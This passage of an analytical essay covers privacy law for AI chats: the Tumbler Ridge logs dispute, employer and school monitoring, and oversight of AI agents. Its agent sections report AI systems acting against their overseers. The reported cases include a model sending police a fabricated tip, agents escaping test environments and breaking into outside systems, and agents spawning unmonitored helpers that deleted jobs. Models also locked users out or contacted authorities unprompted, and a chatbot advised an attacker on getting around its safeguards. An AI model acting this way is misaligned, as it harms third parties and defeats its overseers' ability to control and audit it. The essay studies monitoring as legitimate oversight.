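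The commissioner announced on 27 October that OpenAI had responded by asking the province's Supreme Court to review the order. Holliday (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks court to quash B.C. privacy commissioner's Tumbler Ridge investigation* that the company aimed to quash the investigation itself.

The commissioner's office says the investigation concerns how ChatGPT uses personal information in its answers and whether that use is appropriate, including the possibility that the answers influence people's behaviour. The investigation is therefore not mainly about why OpenAI didn't call the police. It goes beyond the referral threshold to cover what the chatbot did as well as what OpenAI noticed.

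OpenAI is entitled to challenge the order, and users would want it to challenge any authority that exceeded its powers in demanding their chats. But Scassa observes in *Some Quick Thoughts on the Privacy Commissioners' Joint Report of Findings* that American technology companies often dispute the authority of Canadian privacy commissioners. Cases about the facial recognition company Clearview AI are still going through the courts of three provinces. If every inspection starts with years of litigation, the power to inspect deters very little. Courts could reduce the problem by making the company preserve everything and hand over undisputed documents while the case continues.

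The public may now see the chats before the commissioner gets the documents. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that on 3 December a federal judge in California, Jacqueline Scott Corley, ordered the release of the attacker's ChatGPT logs in the lawsuits against OpenAI. The release is due on 8 December. Corley found that OpenAI had given no compelling reason to keep all the logs secret, but the conversations about making weapons and explosives will stay sealed for now.

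OpenAI cited British Columbia's privacy law, but the province opposed secrecy. The company also relied on the Stored Communications Act, but Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. That finding came in a dispute about sealing court documents, so it is limited authority on the Act's scope.

Releasing the logs will let outsiders judge OpenAI's decision far better. But publication is a crude form of inspection because it exposes what a dead teenager confided and may expose people she wrote about. A commissioner could have read the same chats in confidence and compared them with those of other banned users, a comparison outsiders cannot make from a single published case.

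The logs may also reveal failures that a table of flags and referrals would not show. According to CP24, Mother Jones magazine reported in September that ChatGPT had advised the attacker on how to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fiction.

### Government evaluators and users' chats

Some American proposals would put inspectors inside AI companies. Dario Amodei called for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would place government evaluators there, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

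Evaluators can mostly find out how dangerous a model is by testing it and reading the company's safety records. They would need users' chats to answer other questions, such as how an attacker got past the safeguards.

Unlike OpenAI's own reviewers, a government evaluator who reads a chat is bound by the Fourth Amendment, even when working in the company's office. If the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, the company could not show the evaluator what users typed without a warrant, consent, an emergency or another exception. Congress could create an exception for evaluators, but that exception would still have to satisfy the Constitution.

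In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because hotel owners had no chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand first. A law that lets outside evaluators inspect chats would probably need to give AI companies the same chance. That protects the company more than its users, so the law should also state which chats evaluators may see.

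Most of what evaluators need to check requires few chats or none:

| Question | What the evaluator needs | Real chats read |
|---|---|---|
| Does the software catch dangerous requests? | Invented chats to put through it | None |
| How many people does it affect? | The figures in the specimen table | None |
| Do reviewers report people too readily? | A random sample of referrals without names, and their outcomes | Those of about 200 people |
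| How did the company miss a known attacker? | That person's account, with a judge's approval | Those of one person |

A sample of 200 is enough to estimate the share of correct referrals, usually to within about four percentage points. Random sampling is a poor way to find missed attackers. In the example, reviewers wrongly dismiss 9 real planners among 99,009 flags. An evaluator who read the chats behind 1,000 dismissed flags would have about a 9 percent chance of finding any of them. Reading ordinary users' chats in bulk for this purpose would fail the necessity test, because evaluators could measure the same weakness better with invented chats.

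The law would also have to limit what evaluators do with what they read. An evaluator checking the violence classifier might find a user discussing a drug deal or an expired visa. Unless someone's life is in danger, the evaluator should not be free to pass that on, because such disclosures would let the police and immigration authorities obtain chats without a judge's approval.

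## Monitoring by employers and other deployers

When someone uses ChatGPT at work, her employer (the deployer) can often read her chats, and unlike OpenAI's reviewers or a government evaluator, it also decides whether she keeps her job. She won't learn this from the provider's consumer terms, which don't apply to an account her employer manages. OpenAI and Anthropic both refer users of such accounts to their employer's contract and policies, which they may have to ask for.

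### What an administrator can see

Product documentation is more informative than the consumer terms. The main pages are OpenAI's *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account* and *Compliance API documentation* for ChatGPT, and Anthropic's *Retrieve and delete chats, files, and projects* and *Retrieve session transcripts* for Claude.

| | ChatGPT (Enterprise and Edu) | Claude (Enterprise) |
|---|---|---|
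| Chats | Prompts, answers and uploaded files | The same, listed with the user's email address |
| "Private" chats | Message logs include chats that the user has locked with a PIN | Exports include incognito chats |
| AI agents | Logs of runs, triggers, connections to other services and memory events | Transcripts of prompts, answers, and the agent's actions and their results |
| Storage | Chats indefinitely by default; message logs for 30 days, though the employer can download them and keep them longer | Chats for as long as the employer chooses; transcripts of agents on the user's computer for six years by default |
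| Who controls access to messages | The workspace owner | The organisation's primary owner, who can switch the export system on |

The labels in these products can mislead staff. Anthropic's *Use incognito chats* explains that an incognito chat stays out of the user's history but remains in the employer's exports, so an employer could read an employee's question about a miscarriage even if she asked it in an incognito chat. If she deletes a conversation in Claude's Excel add-in, it disappears from her screen, but her employer can still retrieve the transcript until the storage period ends.

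Records of AI agents can reveal more than records of chats. If an employee asks Claude to find a receipt among her files, the transcript may include text from every document Claude opened, and Anthropic does not mask passwords or personal data. The transcript contains only what passed between her computer and Claude, so it leaves out files that the agent never sent.

Employers can also add software that raises alerts, such as Microsoft's Purview compliance tools, which cover Microsoft's own Copilot and can cover ChatGPT Enterprise. An employer chooses keywords or classifiers, and a designated reviewer sees the full text of any prompt that matches. Microsoft replaces usernames with pseudonyms by default and logs reviewers' activity. But an employer can set the software to collect every AI conversation for review.

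If an employee opens a ChatGPT account with her work email address and her employer later takes control of that domain, administrators may gain access to the data in the account. According to ConductAtlas (2026), OpenAI's enterprise privacy page stated until May 2026 that only end users could view their conversations within an organisation. The page now states that administrators can view, export and delete them. OpenAI announced compliance tools for ChatGPT Enterprise in July 2024, so the old wording was probably misleading well before the company changed it.

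### Bărbulescu's messages

The closest precedent for applying surveillance tests to a private employer is the European Court of Human Rights' *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017). Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer in Bucharest, had set up a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. The company banned personal use of its computers. In July 2007 it recorded his messages for about a week. When it then asked him to explain his internet use, he said he had used the account only for work. The company produced a 45-page transcript of his messages to his brother and fiancée, some of them intimate, and dismissed him.

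The Romanian courts upheld the dismissal. Because a private company had done the monitoring, the European Court of Human Rights examined whether Romania had met its duty to protect him. It held that an employer's rules "cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero". Citing *Klass* and *Zakharov*, its rulings on state surveillance, it required national authorities to ensure adequate safeguards against abuse, and it gave them six factors to consider:

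| Factor | What a court should ask | What went wrong in Bărbulescu's case |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Did the employer explain the monitoring clearly and in advance? | He apparently did not know that anyone might read his messages |
| Extent | Did it monitor content or only traffic, how much, for how long, and who saw the results? | It recorded everything he wrote, and the Romanian courts ignored this |
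| Reasons | Did it have legitimate reasons, and weightier ones for reading content? | The courts mentioned only theoretical risks, such as damage to computer systems |
| Less intrusive means | Could it have achieved its aim without reading the full messages? | The courts did not examine this properly |
| Consequences | What happened to the employee, and did the employer use the results only for its stated aim? | He lost his job, and the courts did not weigh that |
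| Safeguards | Did anything prevent the employer from reading content without prior warning? | The courts never established when it first read the messages |

The employee must also be able to take the matter to a court that can examine these factors. The judges found, by eleven votes to six, that Romania had violated Article 8. They awarded Bărbulescu his costs but no damages.

The judgment did not forbid employers to read messages, and it left states wide discretion over how to regulate the practice. Romania lost because its courts had not properly weighed the employee's privacy against the employer's interests. The company had circulated a notice warning that it would monitor misconduct. The employee signed it between 3 and 13 July, but the recording began on 5 July, and the notice did not mention reading messages. An AI policy would have the same faults if staff accepted it after logging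 had started, or if it mentioned only "monitoring".

### When secret monitoring can pass

Two years later, the European Court of Human Rights found that covert filming passed the same test in *López Ribalda and Others v. Spain* (2019). A supermarket near Barcelona had lost more than €82,000 in five months. The manager told staff about new cameras at the doors but not about hidden ones above the tills. Within ten days the hidden cameras had filmed employees stealing goods or helping others to steal them. The company dismissed fourteen people, and five of them took their case to the court.

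The company had not informed its staff, as Spanish law required. The Court still found no violation, by fourteen votes to three. The losses gave the manager reasonable grounds to suspect several people of acting together, and a warning might have defeated the purpose of the surveillance. The cameras covered an area open to the public, and only three people watched the recordings before the company confronted the staff. The company used the recordings only to find and discipline those responsible. The employees could also have complained to Spain's data protection agency, but did not.

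Chatzinikolaou (2019) thinks the ruling weakens employees' privacy, but it still sets important limits. The Court held that the slightest suspicion cannot justify hidden cameras, that only an overriding public or private interest can excuse the lack of notice, and that the other safeguards matter more when notice is not given.

An employer could argue from this case that it may secretly log four people's prompts for ten days if only those four had access to a stolen client list. That argument would be much harder to win than the supermarket's. A cashier works in front of customers, whereas an employee typing to a chatbot is closer to someone working in a closed office, where the Court says the expectation of privacy remains high. *Bărbulescu* also calls for employers to warn employees before reading the content of their messages. The supermarket ruling does not support secretly logging a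 whole workforce in case someone does wrong.

### A firm with 2,000 staff

Suppose an accountancy firm logs every prompt to catch leaks of client data. Its 2,000 employees each send 20 prompts a day, or 200,000 a week in total, and 100 of those contain client details that should not leave the firm. It could do one of three things:

- Store every prompt and search the log for leaks.
- Install software on each computer that looks for client names and account numbers, and blocks the prompt before it goes out. Nobody else sees it.
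- Let prompts through, but have software send suspicious ones to a reviewer and store nothing else.

Suppose the blocking software catches 90 percent of the leaks and wrongly stops 1 in 200 harmless prompts, while the software that searches the log or raises alerts catches 80 percent and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000.

| Each week | Full logging | Local blocking | Review after an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
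| Prompts the employer stores | 200,000 | 0 | 280 |
| Prompts a person needs to read | 280 | 0 | 280 |
| Leaks stopped before the data goes out | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Leaks found afterwards | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Harmless prompts wrongly stopped or read | 200 | 1,000 | 200 |

Full logging finds no more leaks than alerts do, but it also stores 199,720 other prompts a week. If the firm keeps them for six years, it will have more than 60 million records of what its staff didn't know, what worried them and what they thought of their managers.

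The firm can satisfy the first *Bărbulescu* factor with a clear notice that mentions incognito chats and agent transcripts, but the notice doesn't help with the other factors. The log covers everybody's words without limit. If the firm has never had a leak, its reason for logging is as theoretical as the ones the Court rejected. A manager could also use the log to find out who is looking for another job, which has nothing to do with client data. Above all, blocking is less intrusive and protects clients better, because it stops the data before it leaves. Full logging therefore fails the *Bărbulescu* test, and it would probably fail the GDPR's balancing test too.

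Blocking has drawbacks too. The software would wrongly block each employee once every two weeks on average, and staff who find it annoying may switch to a chatbot on their phones, where the firm can't block or log anything. The firm could let staff override a block by giving a reason, and send only the overrides to a reviewer. If staff override 5 percent of the 1,090 blocks, the reviewer reads about 55 prompts a week instead of 280. The software would still miss prompts that describe a client without naming them.

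The best argument for a complete log is that it helps the firm find out, after a leak, what was disclosed and whom it must warn. A sealed log could meet that need if the firm deletes it after 30 days and requires two people, one of them a staff representative, to agree before it is opened. Banks that must by law keep their traders' business communications have a separate reason to store more, but only for the staff and conversations the law covers.

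### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for deployers of *high-risk* systems, which include AI meant to monitor and evaluate employees' behaviour. Software that scores each accountant's prompts for risky behaviour may well be high-risk, while a simple filter for account numbers probably isn't. A chatbot that accountants use to draft letters is not high-risk merely because they use it at work.

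Before an employer uses a high-risk system on workers, it must tell them and their representatives. It must also assign trained people to oversee the system, and it must keep any logs the system generates that are under its control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments adopted that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment and education.

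The duty to keep logs does not justify the accountancy firm storing every prompt, because it concerns the records of the high-risk system, which here is the scoring software. Providers have a separate duty to make such systems capable of logging.

Since February 2025 the Act has also banned AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines apply the ban only to systems that use biometric data, such as faces, voices or typing rhythms. The ban may therefore not cover software that infers from the words of an employee's prompts that she is depressed.

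National labour law can give staff stronger protection. In Germany, a works council, which represents a company's staff, has a say before the employer introduces technology that can monitor them. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court rejected a works council's claim over ChatGPT because staff used private accounts that the employer could not see. That reason would not have applied if the employer had had administrator access to the accounts.

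### Employees in the United States

American employees have much weaker protection. The Fourth Amendment does not bind private employers, and federal communications law lets a company read messages on a system it provides or with the user's consent, which it can obtain through a staff handbook. In *Smyth v. Pillsbury* (1996), a company fired a manager over his emails after assuring staff that it would not intercept their emails or use them as grounds for dismissal. A federal court in Pennsylvania rejected his claim. On those facts, Pillsbury would have had great difficulty satisfying the first *Bărbulescu* factor.

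A few states require notice. New York employers must tell new staff in writing that the company may monitor their email and internet use "at any and all times". That wording satisfies the statute, but a Strasbourg judge would learn almost nothing from it about the nature of the monitoring. In New York, the accountancy firm could probably give this notice and then log every prompt its staff write without showing that it needed to.

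Larger companies in California must still let employees see the personal data their employers hold about them, and federal labour law restricts spying on staff who organise over pay or conditions. Government employees have Fourth Amendment rights, but in *City of Ontario v. Quon* (2010) the Supreme Court allowed a police department to read an officer's pager messages to check whether its monthly limit on texts was too low.

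### Schools and children

A state school is a public authority, so Article 8 applies to it directly in Europe, and the Fourth Amendment applies in the United States. In *New Jersey v. T.L.O.* (1985), the Supreme Court let school officials search a pupil's bag without a warrant if they had reasonable grounds to suspect her, but software that scans every pupil's chats starts without grounds to suspect any particular pupil.

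Schools also have duties of care that accountancy firms lack. Under official guidance in England, they should filter and monitor what pupils do online, and under the Department for Education's *Generative AI: product safety expectations* (2025), products should alert staff when a pupil seems to disclose abuse. The US Children's Internet Protection Act makes monitoring a condition of some federal funding but does not require schools to track identifiable pupils. A school therefore has a better reason than the firm to look for signs of danger, but not necessarily a better reason to keep a log of each child's chats.

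The available evidence concerns older monitoring tools. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that Gaggle, a program that scans pupils' school accounts, had flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months in Lawrence, Kansas. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them non-issues, and more than 200 came from homework. About one flag in three was therefore a real concern, a far higher rate than in the earlier example of planned violence. That rate may justify a conversation with a counsellor, but not an automatic call to the police. Current and former pupils have sued the district, arguing that the scanning is an unreasonable search.

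The *Bărbulescu* factors need some adjustment for children. A notice protects a twelve-year-old less, because the child can't refuse the school's account or quit as an employee could, so the other safeguards must be stronger. The school should limit alerts to a few serious dangers and explain them in words pupils understand. It should also turn the monitoring off when pupils use their own accounts at home. From December 2027 the AI Act will treat software that detects cheating in exams as high-risk. Scanning chats for signs of self-harm reveals far more about a child, but it does not clearly fall within the Act's list of educational uses.

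Who receives an alert matters more in a school than in a firm. If a girl tells a chatbot that her father hits her, the alert should go to a staff member trained in child protection and should not automatically go to her parents. Stored chats create a related risk in the United States, where parents can generally inspect the education records of a child under 18. A chat log that the school keeps under the girl's name may count as such a record.

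## Overseeing AI agents, and how that differs from watching people

A school that scans a pupil's chats has to justify doing so because the pupil has rights. The AI system that answers her has no recognised right to privacy, so the necessity and proportionality tests protect nobody when a company records only what a machine did. Recording should then be the default, and the company should have to explain any gap in its record of an AI agent's actions, whereas detectives must explain why they want to record a suspect's calls.

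An agent can send emails, change files and spend money faster than anyone can watch, and thousands of copies of the same faulty model may be running at once. Recording an agent also does none of the harm that counts against recording a person, since software has no family life to expose and no job to lose. Even monitoring an agent secretly needs hardly any justification, whereas a company needs a strong one to film its cashiers secretly.

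### What developers record, and why

An agent acts through *tool calls*, which are requests from the model to other software, for example to search a mailbox or send an email. A full log contains these calls and their results, the files the agent changed, its messages to other agents, and its *chain of thought*, which is the reasoning the model writes while working out what to do next.

The most ordinary use of such a log is debugging. If an agent keeps booking trains for the wrong date, its tool calls may show that it swaps the day and the month.

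Developers also search logs for misbehaviour. In July 2026 an Anthropic model was running a test on randomly selected websites when it reached a Philadelphia police page for tips about unsolved murders. It submitted an invented tip, posing as someone who might know about the case. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police system marked the tip as spam, so no investigator spent time on it. Anthropic discovered the incident 72 days later. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups it with other cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw or avoided a fee to reach data. The company considers the real-world impact of these cases minimal. Still, the delay suggests that recording everything achieves little unless someone checks the records promptly.

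Investigators need logs most after a serious accident. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a restricted test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR had to read about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of words or word fragments long, and 1.2 million file fragments from a message board that the agents had set up without permission. METR's team used AI to read this material, which cost roughly $400,000, and could not be certain that the AI was reporting accurately.

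Anthropic had a similar problem after finding that Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four incidents. It then searched roughly 481 million. Software looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 percent, to Claude for closer review. The search found all four incidents and nothing else as bad. A company that searched 481 million private chats to confirm four incidents would struggle to call that proportionate, but when the transcripts are of software at work, the main drawback is the computing time.

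Without monitoring records, an accident caused by an AI agent can go unexplained. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic described an internal agent that started helper agents outside the company's monitoring. One of the helpers deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic believes the helper meant to delete only its own jobs, but the company has no monitoring record that could confirm this.

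### Reading a model's reasoning

European human rights law protects a person's unspoken thoughts absolutely, so no benefit can justify forcing someone to reveal them. The nearest equivalent in a model is its written reasoning, which is among the most useful things to monitor. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) explains that monitoring this reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring the model's actions and outputs alone. For example, a harmless-looking command to copy a file may be routine or may be the first step in misbehaviour, and the reasoning can show which it is.

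But a model doesn't always write down what drives its behaviour. In July Anthropic attributed the break-ins mainly to operational failures, because the models' reasoning regularly described the real internet as a simulation. Anthropic then re-ran parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, examined the models' internal activity, and concluded that the reasoning had been biased towards that explanation. It acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote. Investigators should therefore treat written reasoning as fallible evidence and check it against the record of actions.

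### Monitoring agents inside AI companies

Developers use their own models to write code, run experiments and test newer models, often before anyone outside has access to them. Anthropic describes the danger as a model misusing its access to plant security flaws or influence an organisation's decisions. Its 2025 pilot risk report already covered monitoring of proposed code changes and automatic after-the-fact monitoring of how staff used its programming agent, Claude Code.

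According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran but had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterwards. By the end of August it had extended after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal uses of its most capable agents. It had also added software that can block an attempt to break out of a test, end the task and alert a person. In October it turned off internet access for Claude in all internal testing until it could confirm that its safeguards reliably caught such behaviour.

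OpenAI is also expanding automated monitoring that follows its models' reasoning and tool use in real time, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

Reviewers still need to exercise careful judgement, however much is recorded. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives, which left those tasks in use for longer. Reviewers of people's chats can make the same mistake. A company can simply have a second reviewer read a machine's transcript, but reading more of people's chats intrudes further on their privacy.

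### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act makes logging a legal requirement for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 12* page gives the text: such systems must be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help with three tasks:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially
- the provider's monitoring of the system after it goes on the market
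- the deployer's monitoring of the system in use

According to another version of *Article 12* with current start dates, the duty starts in December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, when the employers' duties also start, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Providers and deployers must generally keep their logs for at least six months.

The duty covers an agent that ranks job applicants but not one that orders printer paper. The Act also largely exempts testing before a system goes on the market, so Article 12 probably would not have covered a test like the one in Philadelphia even if it had taken place in Europe.

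Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also remain aware that they may trust the system too readily. If the recruitment agent rejects every applicant with a career gap, a manager needs a record of its decisions to notice the pattern, and the power to overrule the agent.

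If a system identifies people at a distance from their faces or other physical features, Article 12 of the Act requires it to be able to log the input that produced a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. Article 14 generally requires two people to do this verification. The log used to hold the system accountable therefore also contains information about the person matched and the people who checked the match.

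*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* calls for recording more of what people do when they work with AI. It argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough to comply with the Act, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible for what, or from people not exercising oversight. If a manager approves 300 rejections in two minutes, an investigator can't tell what went wrong from the model's output alone. But a log of her every hesitation would also be a measure of her performance at work. Recording that she approved each rejection, and when, would reveal the failure without storing everything she typed.

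### People in the machine's records

Most agent logs contain information about people because agents work on people's messages and files. If a woman lets an agent sort her email, the log may record her own words and those of friends who, unlike her, never accepted the provider's terms.

Staff appear in these records too. When Anthropic monitors Claude Code, an engineer's instructions are in the same session as the agent's actions. The company needs little justification to check whether the agent planted a security flaw, but the *Bărbulescu* factors apply if a manager uses the log to find out how often the engineer needed help. Contractors are in a similar position. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for eleven months. Searching those chats for dangerous requests would be a sensible safety measure, but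 it would also mean searching what contractors had typed.

Even training and testing systems can hold private material. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed 53 instances in which its agents had posted ChatGPT users' images to image-hosting sites (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*). The links were not publicly listed, and OpenAI had most of the images removed. The users had not opted out of model training, but few of them probably expected an agent to publish their pictures.

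In the OpenAI case, privacy is also a reason both for and against monitoring the agents closely. Close monitoring could have protected those users by catching the leak sooner, but a reviewer who investigates the leak may have to look at their pictures.

### One agent log, line by line

Suppose the man with damp at 14 Mill Lane asks an AI agent to deal with his landlord, Mr Okafor. He gives it access to his email and documents. The log might contain these entries:

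| | Entry | What it contains | Whom or what it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Session start | The time, the model version and the agent's permissions | The machine |
| 2 | Instruction | The tenant's request, which mentions his asthma | The tenant |
| 3 | Reasoning | A plan to find earlier emails before writing | The machine |
| 4 | Tool call | A mailbox search, with six results | The machine, apart from the landlord's name in the search |
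| 5 | Tool result | An email in which Mr Okafor postpones a visit because his wife is having an operation | Mr Okafor and his wife |
| 6 | Reasoning | A guess that the tenant is anxious and short of money | The tenant |
| 7 | Message to a second agent | A request for the local council's rules on damp | The machine |
| 8 | Error | The council's website fails to load, and the agent tries again | The machine |
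| 9 | File change | A new letter of 240 words | The machine, apart from the letter's text |
| 10 | Approval | The tenant reads the letter and clicks "send" | The tenant |
| 11 | Tool call | The email goes out, and the mail server accepts it | The machine, apart from the address and text |

Four of the eleven log entries concern only the machine, four concern only people, and three concern both. Treating the whole log as private would hide the website error and the list of permissions from engineers who need them, while treating it all as machine data would show those engineers details of Mrs Okafor's operation.

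A better rule is to record machine actions by default and to apply the surveillance tests before anyone reads, keeps or shares personal content. The mixed entries contain both, so the rule separates them. For entry 9, the ordinary log can record that the agent created a 240-word file at a certain time, while the text stays in the tenant's documents. For entry 5, the log can record that the agent opened message 4,471 and leave out the message itself.

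Under this rule, reviewers can often do their work without seeing anything private. Suppose a provider runs a million agent tasks a week and its software flags 1,000 of them for unexpected actions. If reviewers can settle 800 of those from the machine entries alone, such as cases where the agent retried a broken website too often, they need to open personal content in only the other 200.

A pointer to message 4,471 is useless if the tenant has since deleted the message, and an investigator may need the exact words because they misled the agent. That justifies keeping a sealed copy of the content for a short period, perhaps 14 days, and longer only for tasks under investigation. The company must justify how long it keeps the copy, as it would for stored chats.

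Machine entries can be revealing too. If the log shows that the agent opened three messages from a cancer clinic, a reader can guess their subject without seeing the text. If the log identifies the tenant's account, even entry 8 may count as his personal data under the GDPR. The company can easily justify keeping a record of a website error, but it should replace names and addresses with codes, limit access and set a date for deletion.

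### Reasoning that profiles the user

Entry 6 is the hardest to classify because a machine wrote it about a person. Its classification depends on whom it describes, not on who or what wrote it. In *Nowak v. Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were the candidate's personal data. By the same logic, a model's guess that a tenant is short of money is the tenant's personal data, and he can ask for a copy.

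Such a guess can do more harm than anything he typed. He never said he had money problems, and the model may have inferred them from a single remark about his heating bill. If the company later used its logs to choose advertisements or rate accounts for risk, it could treat the guess as a fact.

The two kinds of reasoning are hard to separate, since a model may mention the council's website and the tenant's anxiety in the same sentence. A company should therefore treat all the reasoning from a task as personal if the agent handled someone's private content. Software can still check it for signs of misbehaviour, which is a small intrusion if the software keeps nothing about the user. A person should read the reasoning only if the software flags it, and nobody should use it to build a profile of the user. Reasoning from a test with invented data needs none of these limits.

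### Police demands for agent logs

Logs kept for safety can become evidence. Suppose detectives investigating Mr Okafor for insurance fraud learn that a tenant's AI agent has read emails he sent to the tenant. If the agent's provider copied those emails into its log, the detectives may be able to get them there even after both men delete the originals. Where companies promise to give notice of government demands, the promise covers their users, so the provider might tell the tenant about a demand for the log but would not tell Mr Okafor.

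The best protection is for the provider not to keep the emails. If it keeps machine log entries for six months and personal content for 14 days, detectives who ask for the records in the third month can learn from the provider when the agent opened a message but not what Mr Okafor wrote. They can still seek a warrant for his mailbox.

Deleting everything would go too far, because an agent log can also help clear someone. If the agent had sent Mr Okafor a threat that the tenant never saw, the tenant's best defence would be the lack of an approval at entry 10. This is a good reason to keep records of approvals for as long as records of the agent's actions, even though approvals concern a person.

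The Philadelphia tip is a much easier case. Anthropic's own test produced it, so telling the police would not have exposed any user's private words. The company found the incident on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, a nine-day delay that privacy did not justify.

### Agents that report their users

An agent with access to email could also contact the police itself. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed that, in some tests, Claude Opus 4 sometimes locked users out of systems or emailed journalists and law enforcement. The tests presented the model with evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users, gave it powerful tools and told it to act boldly. O'Reilly, the technology publisher, carried a commentary expressing concern that such "whistle-blowing" models would cause a sharp rise in false positives, which would endanger real people.

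A simple calculation supports this worry. Suppose agents carry out 10 million tasks a week, and ten of them involve a serious crime. If the agents report all ten and wrongly report 1 in 100,000 of the other tasks, the police receive about 110 reports, of which only about 9 percent are right. An agent may misread a novelist's notes or a fraud investigator's files, and somebody could plant false documents for it to find. The Philadelphia model had no user to accuse, but it sent the police a fabricated account presented as coming from a human witness.

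A report to the police shares personal content, so under the rule the surveillance tests apply in full. If an agent makes the report on its own, it also fails Cheon and colleagues' requirement that a person decide on any report. An agent that comes across apparent evidence of a crime can refuse to continue and alert a designated person at the provider or deployer. It should not contact the authorities on its own initiative, though it can call an ambulance if its user asks for one.

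Alerting a designated person may fail if that person works for the wrongdoer. If a factory's agent finds that managers have been falsifying safety tests, an alert to those managers will achieve nothing. A human employee who found this might rightly go to a regulator, but she could also ask colleagues, inspect the machines and answer questions about what she saw, while an agent usually has only the documents in front of it. It is safer for alerts about a deployer's senior managers to go to someone outside their control, such as an independent board member, and for the company to preserve the relevant log so that a regulator can examine it.

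### Whether AI systems have interests of their own

All of this assumes the AI itself has no interests at stake. Anthropic has said it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, meaning whether their interests matter for their own sake. In October 2026 it announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards them, according to Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain? Anthropic bans 'cruel' behaviour towards its models* (2026). The ban took effect on 12 November and covers only extreme cases, not ordinary frustration or dark fiction.

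Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. He has called protecting their welfare "very dangerous" (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake*, 2026). He thinks that models trained to believe their welfare matters will be very hard to control. This claim is about the effects of training, so it could be right even if he is wrong about consciousness.

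The disagreement matters less for monitoring than it might seem, because an interest in not suffering is different from an interest in privacy. England has required cameras in slaughterhouses since 2018 to protect animals, and few people would say that filming the animals wrongs them. If models could suffer, detailed logs would probably be among the best ways to find out when and why.

The default would need to change only if there were good evidence that being observed was itself bad for a model, and no such evidence exists today. If it emerged, a company would have to justify reading a model's reasoning out of curiosity, though it could still easily justify reading it to prevent a break-in.

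However, concern for models could lead to more monitoring of people. To enforce its ban on cruelty to models, Anthropic has to identify cruel users from their chats. Someone who types abuse at a chatbot for weeks may be in severe distress, and a reviewer who reads those messages will learn a good deal about why. Anthropic should list enforcement of the ban as a separate purpose for monitoring and show that letting the model end the conversation would not be enough.
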